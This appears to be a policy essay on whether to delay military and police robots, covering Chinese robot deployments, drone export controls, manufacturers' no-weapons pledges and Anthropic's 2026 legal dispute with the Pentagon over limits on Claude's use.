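China's government has shown off many police and military robots, but far fewer do regular work. The best-documented are traffic robots made by SUPCON, a Hangzhou company. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that SUPCON had nearly 50 at work in about eight cities by August 2026 and expected almost 200 by the end of the year. They stand at junctions from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., signal with mechanical arms and warn riders without helmets. They move between set positions without remote control, but they carry no weapons and cannot arrest anyone. People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes one working across a junction from a human officer. SUPCON says the robots have cut some offences by more than 40%, but Reuters could not verify this.

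A robot dog from Nexwise is more troubling. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) reports that it responds by itself to more than 200 situations and fires a net at a person who raises a knife. The company has sold the dogs to 30 cities, and places such as Zhuhai use them on patrol. A net is meant to incapacitate, so a dog that chooses when to fire one is an autonomous weapon. Tay saw the machine at a police technology fair while on a visit organised by a Chinese public diplomacy association. Sales to 30 cities don't show how many dogs are on patrol, whether police let them fire without permission, or whether one has ever caught a real suspect.

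| Robot | Best evidence of use | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| SUPCON traffic robot | nearly 50 in about eight cities | daily duty in a pilot scheme |
| Humanoid traffic robot from DEEP Robotics | Hangzhou Marathon, November 2026 | a public event |
| Nexwise net-firing dog | sales to 30 cities, patrols in several places | patrols, with the net shown at a fair |
| Armed Unitree robots | PLA exercises | military training |
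| Military humanoid | public unveiling, December 2026 | demonstration |

The marathon robot watched junctions and issued warnings, according to the company's account, reported in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026). *GT on the spot* (Zhao, 2026) reports that exhibitors at the fair Tay visited showed a robot dog that detects toxic gas and a bomb-disposal robot under human control.

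The PLA is further from using humanoids than its publicity implies. Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot with troops on an exercise, and an armed version of a wheeled Unitree "robot wolf" appeared in joint drills in 2026, according to *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026). The humanoid unveiled in December is for reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous work, according to *Robot Soldiers In The Making?* (Sruti, 2026). But Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, studies and other records and found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit. Baptista says the machines use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

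Chinese researchers have detailed plans. In an August 2025 paper, a team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology modelled two assault teams of soldiers and robots, with six robots in total, clearing an occupied building room by room. The researchers assumed equipment that could exist within five to ten years, and did not specify how the robots would treat civilians. The US Army has its own competition for military humanoids, but it offers at most $1.25 million for follow-on contracts.

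None of this means America has to buy police robots. A robot that directs traffic in Hangzhou gives China no direct advantage in a war. It helps China militarily only if the orders and experience make its manufacturers better at building weapons.

### The case against delay

American military robots differ because other democracies, such as Taiwan, rely on American forces. If a delay made it harder for the United States to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Americans would have protected their own democracy from a possible future coup by putting the democracy of more than 20 million people at greater risk. Forethought concedes in a footnote to its own proposals that "[p]rotecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition."

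Congress could not make up for the lost time by lifting the delay when a war began. Steckler argues that what the armed forces build, test and practise with beforehand will matter far more than what they improvise under fire. In Iraq and Afghanistan, hundreds of American soldiers and marines died because of delays of several years in supplying mine-resistant vehicles, even though the need was urgent and the technology was not exotic. Drone companies also improve through repeated orders and tests, as the rapid gain in range between the two competitions suggests. If the orders stopped, some small suppliers would leave the business and take their skills with them. China would not have to wait while the United States wrote its safeguards, and the Pentagon has little time to spare because it is slow.

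In the invented example at the start, a five-year delay lowered the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. Suppose that the chance of a war with China over the relevant period is one in five, and that losing it would be as bad as a takeover at home. On this rough calculation, the delay does net harm if it raises the chance of losing such a war, should one happen, by more than five percentage points. Someone who thinks a takeover would be much worse than defeat can accept a larger increase in that risk. But a delay that seriously weakened American forces in the Pacific would be hard to defend on any plausible figures.

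### Weapons that fail

One reply is that rushing weapons into service can also weaken an army. The Army and Marine Corps rushed the M-16 rifle into Vietnam, where it jammed on the troops using it. In the Second World War, engine trouble destroyed more B-29 bombers than the enemy did. Replicator fielded its Switchblades quickly by Pentagon standards, but limited testing had not prepared them for electronic jamming in Ukraine. Despite this record, the Pentagon decided in May 2025 to cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Commanders won't use a weapon they don't trust, so skipping tests may not even speed up deployment.

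This is a good argument for testing, but it justifies only as much delay as the tests need. It is also weaker for cheap drones. Ukraine has cut its approval process from between one and two years to as little as two weeks, because soldiers can throw away a bad drone and try another. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". Large autonomous machines are less disposable, and a faulty one can kill the soldiers beside it, so the argument is strongest for the kind of robot that could eventually replace human enforcers.

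### Keeping foreign and domestic use apart

Another reply is that the United States could send robots to fight abroad and still forbid their use at home. How much military advantage it would lose depends on spillover, the share of that advantage that comes from also deploying robots at home. Spillover can come through factories, training data or practical experience.

Police and military robots use the same motors, batteries, cameras and controllers, so police orders could lower the price of weapons, but these orders are currently too small to matter. ICE planned to spend at most $2 million on Spot robots, less than 0.3% of the cost of the systems sent to Central Command. China's example suggests that ordinary commercial sales do far more than police orders to build an industry, and a ban on armed police robots would not affect those sales.

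Spillover could grow if police forces became major buyers of robots. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots in July 2026. The ban partly shields American manufacturers from cheaper Chinese rivals while they look for early buyers, and large police orders would help them. But the government could instead support the industry by buying unarmed robots for warehouses, hospitals or firefighting.

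Police work would also contribute little of the training data that soldiers need most, because city streets have few camouflaged vehicles, decoys or jammers. The armed forces already waste much of the data they have. The manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that its data was "all over the place" and unlabelled, and Steckler quotes an official who said much the same about the Navy's warships. Organising and labelling that data would help more than collecting new data from police work. Engineers would learn from police robots how civilians react to armed machines, which might be useful to an occupying army but has little bearing on a war at sea around Taiwan.

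A purely domestic limit would therefore reduce military strength very little. But the similarities that let a country give up police robots with little military loss also make it easy to use military robots for police work. A walking robot needs the same balance, vision and navigation in either job. The second American drone competition had a category for close-quarters battle, and an aircraft that can hunt soldiers inside a building can also search a legislature. The Chinese plan to clear a building floor by floor with robots resembles what President Yoon wanted his troops to do in Seoul.

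Robots would even be easier to operate at home than in a war. Many of the technical problems in Steckler's study come from an enemy who jams signals, hides behind smoke and builds decoys. A government using robots in its own capital has working satellite navigation, accurate maps and a mobile phone network. The driverless taxi company Waymo already has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, though it still relies on remote staff for difficult situations. Telling a legislator from an aide or removing someone without injury would be harder, but a plotter might accept mistakes that a cautious police department would need to fix before using the robots.

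### How quickly robots could turn inward

Troop deployments give a rough idea of how quickly military robots could be deployed at home. In Seoul, the helicopters arrived 73 minutes after Yoon declared martial law, despite Colonel Kim's refusals. In June 2025, National Guard soldiers were in Los Angeles the day after President Trump ordered them there. Robots at American bases could travel in the same trucks and aircraft. Their operators would need new maps and target instructions, and would have to remove any geographic lock. This might take hours or days with the unlocking codes but could take much longer without them, so the locks matter more than a rule that only forbids domestic use.

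Many of the robots would already be in the country, because armies train at home and keep much of their equipment there between wars. The first drone competition took place at Fort Benning, where ICE planned to use its Spot robots. A domestic limit has to permit this kind of training, so it can't keep the machines away from the people they might threaten.

Once the army owned robots that could replace soldiers in a coup, a ban on using them at home would delay the coup by days or perhaps weeks, while safeguards take years. The ban would still give officers a clear legal reason to refuse, but it would hardly lengthen the time available for safeguards. Like a police ban, it would delay long-term repression for longer. If the police had no suitable robots and the army had mostly missiles and attack drones, a new regime could need a year or more to equip prisons and patrols.

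The kind of weapon may therefore matter more than where the law allows its use. The table gives rough judgements about the main kinds.

| Machine | Value in a war over Taiwan | Use for a coup or repression at home |
|---|---|---|
| Drone boats and submarines | high | very little |
| Counter-drone systems | high | little, though jammers could ground journalists' drones |
| Drone wingmen | high | little, beyond surveillance and bombing |
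| Long-range attack drones | high | can kill opponents, but cannot arrest or guard them |
| Small drones for fighting in buildings | moderate, mainly in cities | high |
| Armed ground robots and humanoids | unproven | highest, because they could hold buildings and control people |

The weapons America would most need against an invasion fleet are poor substitutes for police and infantry, so Congress could exempt them from any delay and restrict only armed ground robots and drones built to fight indoors. The limit would have to cover the army's stocks as well as police purchases, because the army's robots could otherwise be trucked to the Capitol. A coup plotter could still use attack drones to kill rivals or terrify a crowd, but he would need people to occupy government buildings afterwards.

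This narrower delay would have military disadvantages. Ground robots might save soldiers' lives in Taipei or Korea, and American troops could need to practise with them before a war began. The armed forces could reduce these disadvantages by keeping combat-ready ground robots at bases abroad and training at home with unarmed ones. Bringing a thousand combat-ready robots back from Japan would require aircraft, as well as crews and loading teams who would notice the move and could refuse to help.

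Humanoids are still too unreliable for combat, so America would lose little by waiting now. It could lose much more by waiting beyond about 2030, if the Chinese researchers are right that their assault robots could be available between 2030 and 2035. The work on locks and command limits would therefore need to be largely finished by about 2030.

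## Export limits and the record of armed drones

An American limit on the domestic use of ground robots would not protect people in countries that import their robots. Export restrictions are meant to do that. Governments have barely tried to restrict sales of police robots, so the best evidence on such restrictions comes from armed drones. For years the United States made the most advanced armed drones and sold them to almost no other countries.

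Drones are an imperfect stand-in for police robots, since they cannot arrest anyone or occupy a building, but governments still use them at home. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) mentions Turkey's strikes on the Kurdistan Workers' Party, Nigeria's on Boko Haram and Iraq's on Islamic State. Turkey's gendarmerie and police have their own Bayraktar TB2s, the country's best-selling armed drone, according to the list of buyers in *An International Export Success* (Mitzer and Oliemans, 2021). The earlier *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann) predicted that drones would rarely decide wars between states but that governments would keep using them against terrorists and domestic opponents.

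### A missile rule applied to aircraft

The American refusals were based on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 partners. It is informal, so each partner applies the shared guidelines through its own export laws, and nobody can penalise one that doesn't. The strictest guidelines apply to "Category I", which includes any complete missile or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Partners should refuse to sell these except on "rare occasions", whatever the buyer wants them for, and should never sell the factories that make them. Partners decide case by case whether to sell Category II items, which include less capable aircraft and many parts (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Proposed Missile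 Technology Control Regime Changes*, 2025).

American officials proposed these numbers in 1983, according to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. A specialist at a nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state could build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The range came from a map of Korea, where a missile launched from well behind the border would need to fly about 300 kilometres to reach a useful target. Neither number is relevant to policing, because a drone that drops tear gas on a crowd only has to carry a few kilograms for a few hundred metres. The regime also does not cover police robots on the ground.

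Large drones fell under the rule because most unmanned aircraft in 1987 either flew one way, as targets in missile tests, or made very short surveillance flights, so officials reasonably grouped them with missiles. The American MQ-9 Reaper can stay in the air for a day and return to base, but it carries about 1,700 kilograms, which put it in Category I.

The regime worked fairly well for missiles. CSIS, which wants to scrap much of it, credits it with slowing or reversing programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. The United States and its allies were far ahead in the technology, concentrated on a few dangerous buyers, and agreed to refuse any sale that one partner had refused. China never joined. It promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines, but claims that the drones it exports fall just below the Category I limits.

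### How American policy loosened

In February 2015 the Obama administration published the first American policy specifically for exports of military drones, the State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015). Buyers had to promise not to use the aircraft to conduct unlawful surveillance or "use unlawful force against their domestic populations". Of all the steps in the history of these rules, this one comes closest to the purpose of delaying robots for internal repression.

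President Trump replaced the policy in 2018. In July 2020, his administration began to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which removed the presumption against selling drones such as the Reaper. The change followed years of lobbying by manufacturers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. President Biden kept the change. In January 2025, he also gave officials more freedom to approve Category I sales to partners with strong export controls, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls* (2025).

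In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review drone sales the way it reviews fighter aircraft sales. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an official as saying the change would help the United States become the leading seller of drones, ahead of Turkey and China.

The latest change concerns smaller aircraft, which are closer to what police use. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, raised the flight-time threshold for its national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. Most countries can now buy many drones below that limit without a licence, according to the law firm Steptoe. The rule keeps the controls at 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres. It also keeps stricter controls on small drones that carry certain thermal cameras,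 lasers or navigation sensors, because a buyer could remove these from a cheap drone and use them elsewhere.

### Who sold drones instead

Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann counted 18 more countries that obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies when they first acquired armed drones. The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years. Over the whole period, nondemocracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

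Horowitz and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to American restraint. Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) asked the United States for armed drones, were turned down, and bought Chinese ones. China also scrutinizes buyers less. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, said that one of China's advantages was that it does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies".

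The eightfold difference doesn't prove that American refusals led autocracies to acquire armed drones. Autocracies may have wanted drones more, and some democracies could rely on American forces or wait for American aircraft. The four governments that Washington turned down are better evidence, because they had asked for American drones and then got them elsewhere. But refusing did not keep armed drones away from the people living in those countries, and Washington lost the chance to attach conditions to their use.

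China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries in the decade to 2021, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, whose figures are cited in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. Turkey then overtook China in number of customers. Its TB2 drone generally costs less or performs better than its rivals, according to the International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024). Qatar, Ukraine and Libya received TB2s in 2019, when Libya was under a United Nations arms embargo. Azerbaijan followed in 2020, four countries including Ethiopia in 2021, and at least nine in 2022, including Nigeria, Mali and Burkina Faso. Nigeria ordered 43, according to Shephard Media's *Bayraktar TB2*.

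The table combines Mitzer and Oliemans's count of foreign customers with the approximate payloads that the makers advertise.

| Drone | Seller | Payload | Foreign customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2 | Turkey | 150 kg | 31 |
| Bayraktar Akıncı | Turkey | 1,500 kg | 7 |
| Wing Loong I | China | 200 kg | 7 |
| Wing Loong II | China | 480 kg | 6 |
| CH-4 | China | 345 kg | 6 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | United States | 1,700 kg | 8, some of them for unarmed aircraft |

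The Wing Loong II carries 20 kilograms less than the Category I limit, probably by design. The TB2 carries so much less that Turkey, a partner in the regime, could sell it without breaking any guideline. A small drone with accurate missiles can do most of what a government needs against rebels who have no air defences, so a limit based on the weight of an atomic bomb did not cover the weapon that spread furthest. The Akıncı carries three times the limit, and Turkey sells it anyway. Its maker, Baykar (2026), says it has signed contracts with 36 countries for the TB2 and 16 for the Akıncı, and that its exports totalled $2.2 billion in 2025. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Baykar sold Indonesia twelve Kızılelma unmanned combat jets in May 2026, for delivery from 2028.

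Other measures give a different ranking. The United States and Iran together accounted for 86% of recent military drone exports in SIPRI data reported by Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia*. Because those deliveries went mostly to the armies of Ukraine and Russia, which are at war with each other, they provide little evidence of what an interior minister can buy.

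### What the refusals delayed

American restraint did keep the best aircraft from some buyers. The UAE and several eastern European countries struggled to get them, according to Al-Monitor (2025). Qatar asked for armed drones in 2020, according to the defence news site Quwa, but Washington took until March 2025, about five years, to approve the sale of eight MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper. But Qatar had owned TB2s since 2019. A TB2 is probably good enough for a government that wants to use a drone against its own people, in which case the wait for American aircraft caused no delay.

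Refusing to sell a robot delays the buyer by the extra time needed to get a similar one elsewhere. If an American robot would arrive in two years and a Chinese one in three, refusing the sale gains one year. It gains nothing if the buyer would have chosen the Chinese one anyway. American refusals probably gained more time before 2011, when few other countries could have supplied armed drones. By 2017, CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* counted more than 30 countries that had armed drones or were developing them, and called further spread inevitable.

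CSIS argues that US export limits backfired by encouraging Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own industries and by opening the market to China. Turkey did turn to its own engineers after failing to buy armed American drones. But if the limits had been the main obstacle, relaxing them in 2020 should have brought back more customers than it did. Taiwan and India ordered MQ-9Bs. The Trump administration approved a sale to the UAE in 2020, but the deal stalled, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025 did not revive it. Saudi Arabia was still negotiating for up to 130 MQ-9Bs that November, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia*. Meanwhile Turkey's sales grew faster than ever, evidently partly because of its low prices and lack of conditions.

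Apart from any concerns about buyers' conduct, American officials also refused sales because they feared that rivals would get hold of the technology, according to the Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*. They withheld large drones from Ukraine for the same reason. This kind of restraint can protect the design even if every buyer finds another supplier, but it doesn't help people whose government bought a Chinese drone instead.

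### Tests for police equipment

The United States already restricts exports of some police equipment to protect the people on whom police might use it. American companies need a licence to send handcuffs, batons, riot shields or stun devices to most countries, and since 2020 they have needed one for water cannon. Congress has barred such licences for governments with a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations, unless the president certifies extraordinary circumstances. It also suspended licences for police equipment to China after the Tiananmen massacre. In 2020 the Commerce Department began considering human rights when reviewing nearly all export licences, including those for ordinary technology.

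European Union governments must refuse to license arms exports if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer would use the arms for internal repression. A separate EU regulation bans trade in equipment whose only practical use is torture or execution, and requires permission to export goods such as portable shock weapons and pepper spray. It also covers mountable equipment that spreads irritant chemicals over a wide area, which would probably include a tear-gas sprayer built for a drone.

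Most Western exporters share control lists that cover robots designed for military use, so exporting a robot with a factory-fitted gun would normally require a licence. An unarmed robot dog often needs none, and a foreign police force can arm it after delivery, as the Dallas police did with their bomb-disposal robot. Ukraine's army and Islamic State both armed cheap commercial drones from the Chinese company DJI, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The EU's dual-use rules let officials stop exports of unlisted products over internal repression only if the products are cyber-surveillance technology, though a member state may add other goods on human rights grounds. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that existing controls only partly address the problem of armed drones and that no binding international agreement is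 devoted to them.

One answer is to control sales by customer. Drones that the August 2026 rule freed from most licensing still need a licence if they are going to a military user in certain countries, including China and Russia, and American regulations count national police as military users. The Commerce Department could add ground robots to that rule and extend it to more countries. Exporters would then need a licence to sell a robot dog to an interior ministry, but not to a warehouse in the same city. Police could still buy through a front company, but that is difficult to hide for thousands of machines that need maintenance.

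A human rights test also applies only to the government that places the order, and a different government may end up with the robots. Niger had an elected president when it received its TB2s in 2022. Soldiers overthrew him in July 2023 and took control of the drones. An exporter can then withhold spare parts and ammunition, as the United States can with its own drones. This would hamper a regime that relied on robots for years of daily repression, but it would not stop a coup, because a coup can be over in a night.

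### Looking for a scarce part

Even if complete robots are easy to buy, a government might still control a component. Canada tried this with the TB2, a Turkish drone that Azerbaijan used in its 2020 war with Armenia. Early TB2s carried a Canadian camera that finds targets and guides missiles to them. Canada suspended exports of the camera to Turkey in October 2020 and cancelled the permits in April 2021. According to Mitzer and Oliemans, the TB2s that Ethiopia and Kyrgyzstan got in 2021 had a camera from the Turkish company Aselsan, and Turkmenistan's had one from the German company Hensoldt. Turkey delivered TB2s to more new countries in 2021 than in 2020. Although the camera was hard to make, two other companies could make an adequate one.

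Advanced AI chips are scarce because only a few companies can design or manufacture them. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China since 2022, but has recently loosened its controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden rule that would have limited sales to most of the world, and that December Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The restrictions target large data-centre chips, which companies use to train AI. A robot carries a much smaller processor, and its maker can train the software once and copy it onto every machine. Chip controls might therefore slow a Chinese manufacturer, and so delay its customers, but they would not slow a foreign police force that wants to buy finished robots.

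Software is even harder to stop at a border, because anyone who obtains a copy can make more. SIPRI has examined how export controls apply to algorithms, training data and AI models that arms makers take from civilian products. A robot maker keeps some control after a sale if its machines need regular updates from its servers. Its government can use that control to disable robots abroad, which gives a cautious ruler a reason to buy them from another supplier.

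China dominates the production of motors, magnets and batteries, and its own restrictions have had clear effects. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, over sales to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier, limited customers to one battery per drone, and did not expect a replacement supplier until the following spring. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of certain rare earth magnets. Elon Musk said the requirement was affecting Tesla's humanoid robot, whose arm motors use the magnets, and that China wanted assurances that they were not for military use.

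Restrictions on common parts are easier to evade. China has limited exports of some drone parts since 2023, but Ukraine still mass-produces drones, many with Chinese components. Small motors and cameras have so many legitimate buyers that traders can easily resell them. A control on parts seems to work best when it targets one company that cannot quickly find another supplier, and even then it may gain only a few months.

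On 5 August 2026 China tightened its controls again, this time only for the United States. Officials now review exports of listed drones, key components and related technology case by case, and American buyers cannot use simplified licences, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.* (2026). American import bans already keep out many finished Chinese drones, so the restriction on parts matters more. It is too early to say how much that restriction has slowed American production. If it does slow production, American police and soldiers will get drones later, and China's export limit will have delayed their use on Americans, though that is unlikely to be its purpose.

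Western governments also could not enforce a parts embargo on police robots without China, which makes most of the parts and sells most of the world's humanoids. If China joined an embargo, it would be restricting its own customers.

Export limits can also slow deployment at home if a manufacturer depends on foreign sales. Baykar says that 83% of its revenue since 2003 has come from exports and that it paid for its projects itself. A Turkish ban on drone exports would have left it with far less money to develop aircraft for Turkey's gendarmerie and police. An American ban would slow deployment at home less, because the Pentagon pays for much of the development of American military robots.

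## Companies that refuse to arm robots or supply the software

A manufacturer can refuse sales that its government would allow, and it can start years before a law could take effect. But its refusal doesn't bind other companies, and it can reverse the policy whenever it likes.

### The 2022 pledge

On 6 October 2022, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (Business Wire, 2022). They pledged that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots". They made the same promise about their robotics software and said they would not help others arm the robots. They also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse. Boston Dynamics has since backed the Massachusetts bill.

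The promise does not cover robots designed as weapons from the start. The signatories also said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. Their stated concern was robots "widely available to the public", and *Boston Dynamics really does not want you to add weapons* describes the letter as mostly about unauthorised misuse by members of the public. The letter does not stop signatories from selling unarmed robots to police or soldiers, so Boston Dynamics could sell Spot to ICE without breaking the promise.

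In May 2024, less than two years after this pledge, Chinese troops took a robot dog with a rifle on its back to an exercise in Cambodia, and it appeared to be a Unitree model. Unitree broke its promise if it knowingly supplied the army, but the army may have bought the robots elsewhere and armed them itself, which the promise did nothing to prevent. The signatories had said they would review customers' intended uses when possible, but that is hardly practical for robot dogs as cheap as Unitree's.

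### Axon, Skydio and Foundation

In June 2022, days after the Uvalde school shooting, Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser-armed drone and proposed putting such drones in schools. A few weeks earlier, the company's AI ethics board had voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial with police. Within days of the announcement, Axon paused the project and nine members of the ethics board resigned. EFF attributes the pause to a large national backlash.

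Axon has built up a drone business since then. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, which makes small indoor drones, and in 2024 it bought Dedrone, which makes defences against drones. It also works with Skydio, a leading supplier of police drones. Axon therefore owns both a weapon and a drone that could carry one indoors, so it could probably resume the project quickly. Its pause may have kept armed drones out of schools for up to four years, until Campus Guardian Angel's trials, though Axon might have needed much of that time to develop its own drone.

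Skydio gave up its limits on weaponising its drones, though no new law or contract required it to. In 2020 the company said it would not weaponise its self-flying technology, according to Hollister's *Skydio says it's not pivoting away from consumer drones*. On 15 June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on the podcast Decoder that he had "gotten some things wrong" in this area. He now thinks that companies that set such limits end up on the wrong side of moral questions, and that weaponisation is "not our place to decide". DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) pointed out that the old principles were still on Skydio's website when he spoke.

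Bry was answering a question about the military and did not announce an armed police drone. But Skydio supplies fleets of drones to police departments. EFF concluded that whether American police arm their drones now depends more on manufacturers' ethics than on law.

Sankaet Pathak founded Foundation in 2024 to build humanoid robots that carry weapons. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post report, describes a May 2026 video in which the company's Phantom robot loads a mortar. Pathak wants the robots to act with less human involvement when they have under a minute to save lives. The company says it has tested them in Ukraine and holds a $24 million Pentagon contract, about nineteen times the maximum the US Army's own humanoid competition offers for follow-on work. Eric Trump, the president's son, is one of the company's backers.

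Pathak argues that American companies cannot keep refusing to arm robots when China and Russia don't share their scruples. But China does not appear to have armed humanoids in service either, so he is not obviously catching up with anyone. His company shows that established manufacturers leave a market open to newcomers when they refuse, but refusing may still gain the time a newcomer needs to match them. Boston Dynamics has been in business since 1992, whereas Foundation's robot still moved gingerly in its own video. Ryan Gariepy, a founder of Clearpath, told Duncan that the technology isn't ready and that such systems "fail in unexpected ways". In 2014 Clearpath became the first robotics company to join an international campaign against autonomous weapons.

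### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most serious dispute so far has been over software. Anthropic makes Claude, a general-purpose AI model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the department prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes emails and memos from both sides, calls these terms a purely contractual limit. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the department used Claude.

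In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current AI too unreliable to control them. Without proper oversight, he wrote, they could not be trusted to show the judgement that professional troops "exhibit every day". He also argued that the law on surveillance had not kept up. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant,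 and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This could help a ruler find his opponents with far fewer police.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses to allow. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael asked Amodei in early December about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. In a later court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If a general did have to call a software company during a missile attack, any defence department would have good reason to refuse the contract. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational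 decisions beyond its terms of use.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that military contractors could do no business with it.

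Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. In a supporting memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and called the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

The department relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, and that one of the laws, Section 3252, did not allow the designation. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Lin also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

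Anthropic had to bring its challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation because they did not want to manage the military's AI purchases "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld Claude's exclusion two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a risk covered by the Act. Both judges in that majority had stressed at the May hearing how unpredictable such models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

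Claude therefore remains excluded from the department's systems despite Lin's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November.

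Among Anthropic's rivals, Elon Musk's xAI accepted "all lawful uses" four days before the deadline, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. OpenAI said it had secured protections against the use of its models in autonomous weapons, but Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater". In August 2026 OpenAI published a principle against supporting the use of force "without appropriate levels of human authorization", Duncan reports. That wording is close to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and about as vague. By early May the Pentagon had signed seven companies for classified work, according to IBTimes UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment*. Roth's *Pentagon strikes classified AI deals with OpenAI, Google, and Nvidia* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among them.

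There is no sign that Anthropic's refusal delayed an autonomous weapon. If Amodei was right about reliability, Claude could not have controlled one well. The armed forces kept using Claude for other work, including extensively in the war with Iran, according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026). The refusal may have done more to speed up safeguards, because Senate Democrats responded by pushing for limits on autonomous weapons in the defence bill. If those limits become law, they will apply to every supplier.

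### When a refusal causes a delay

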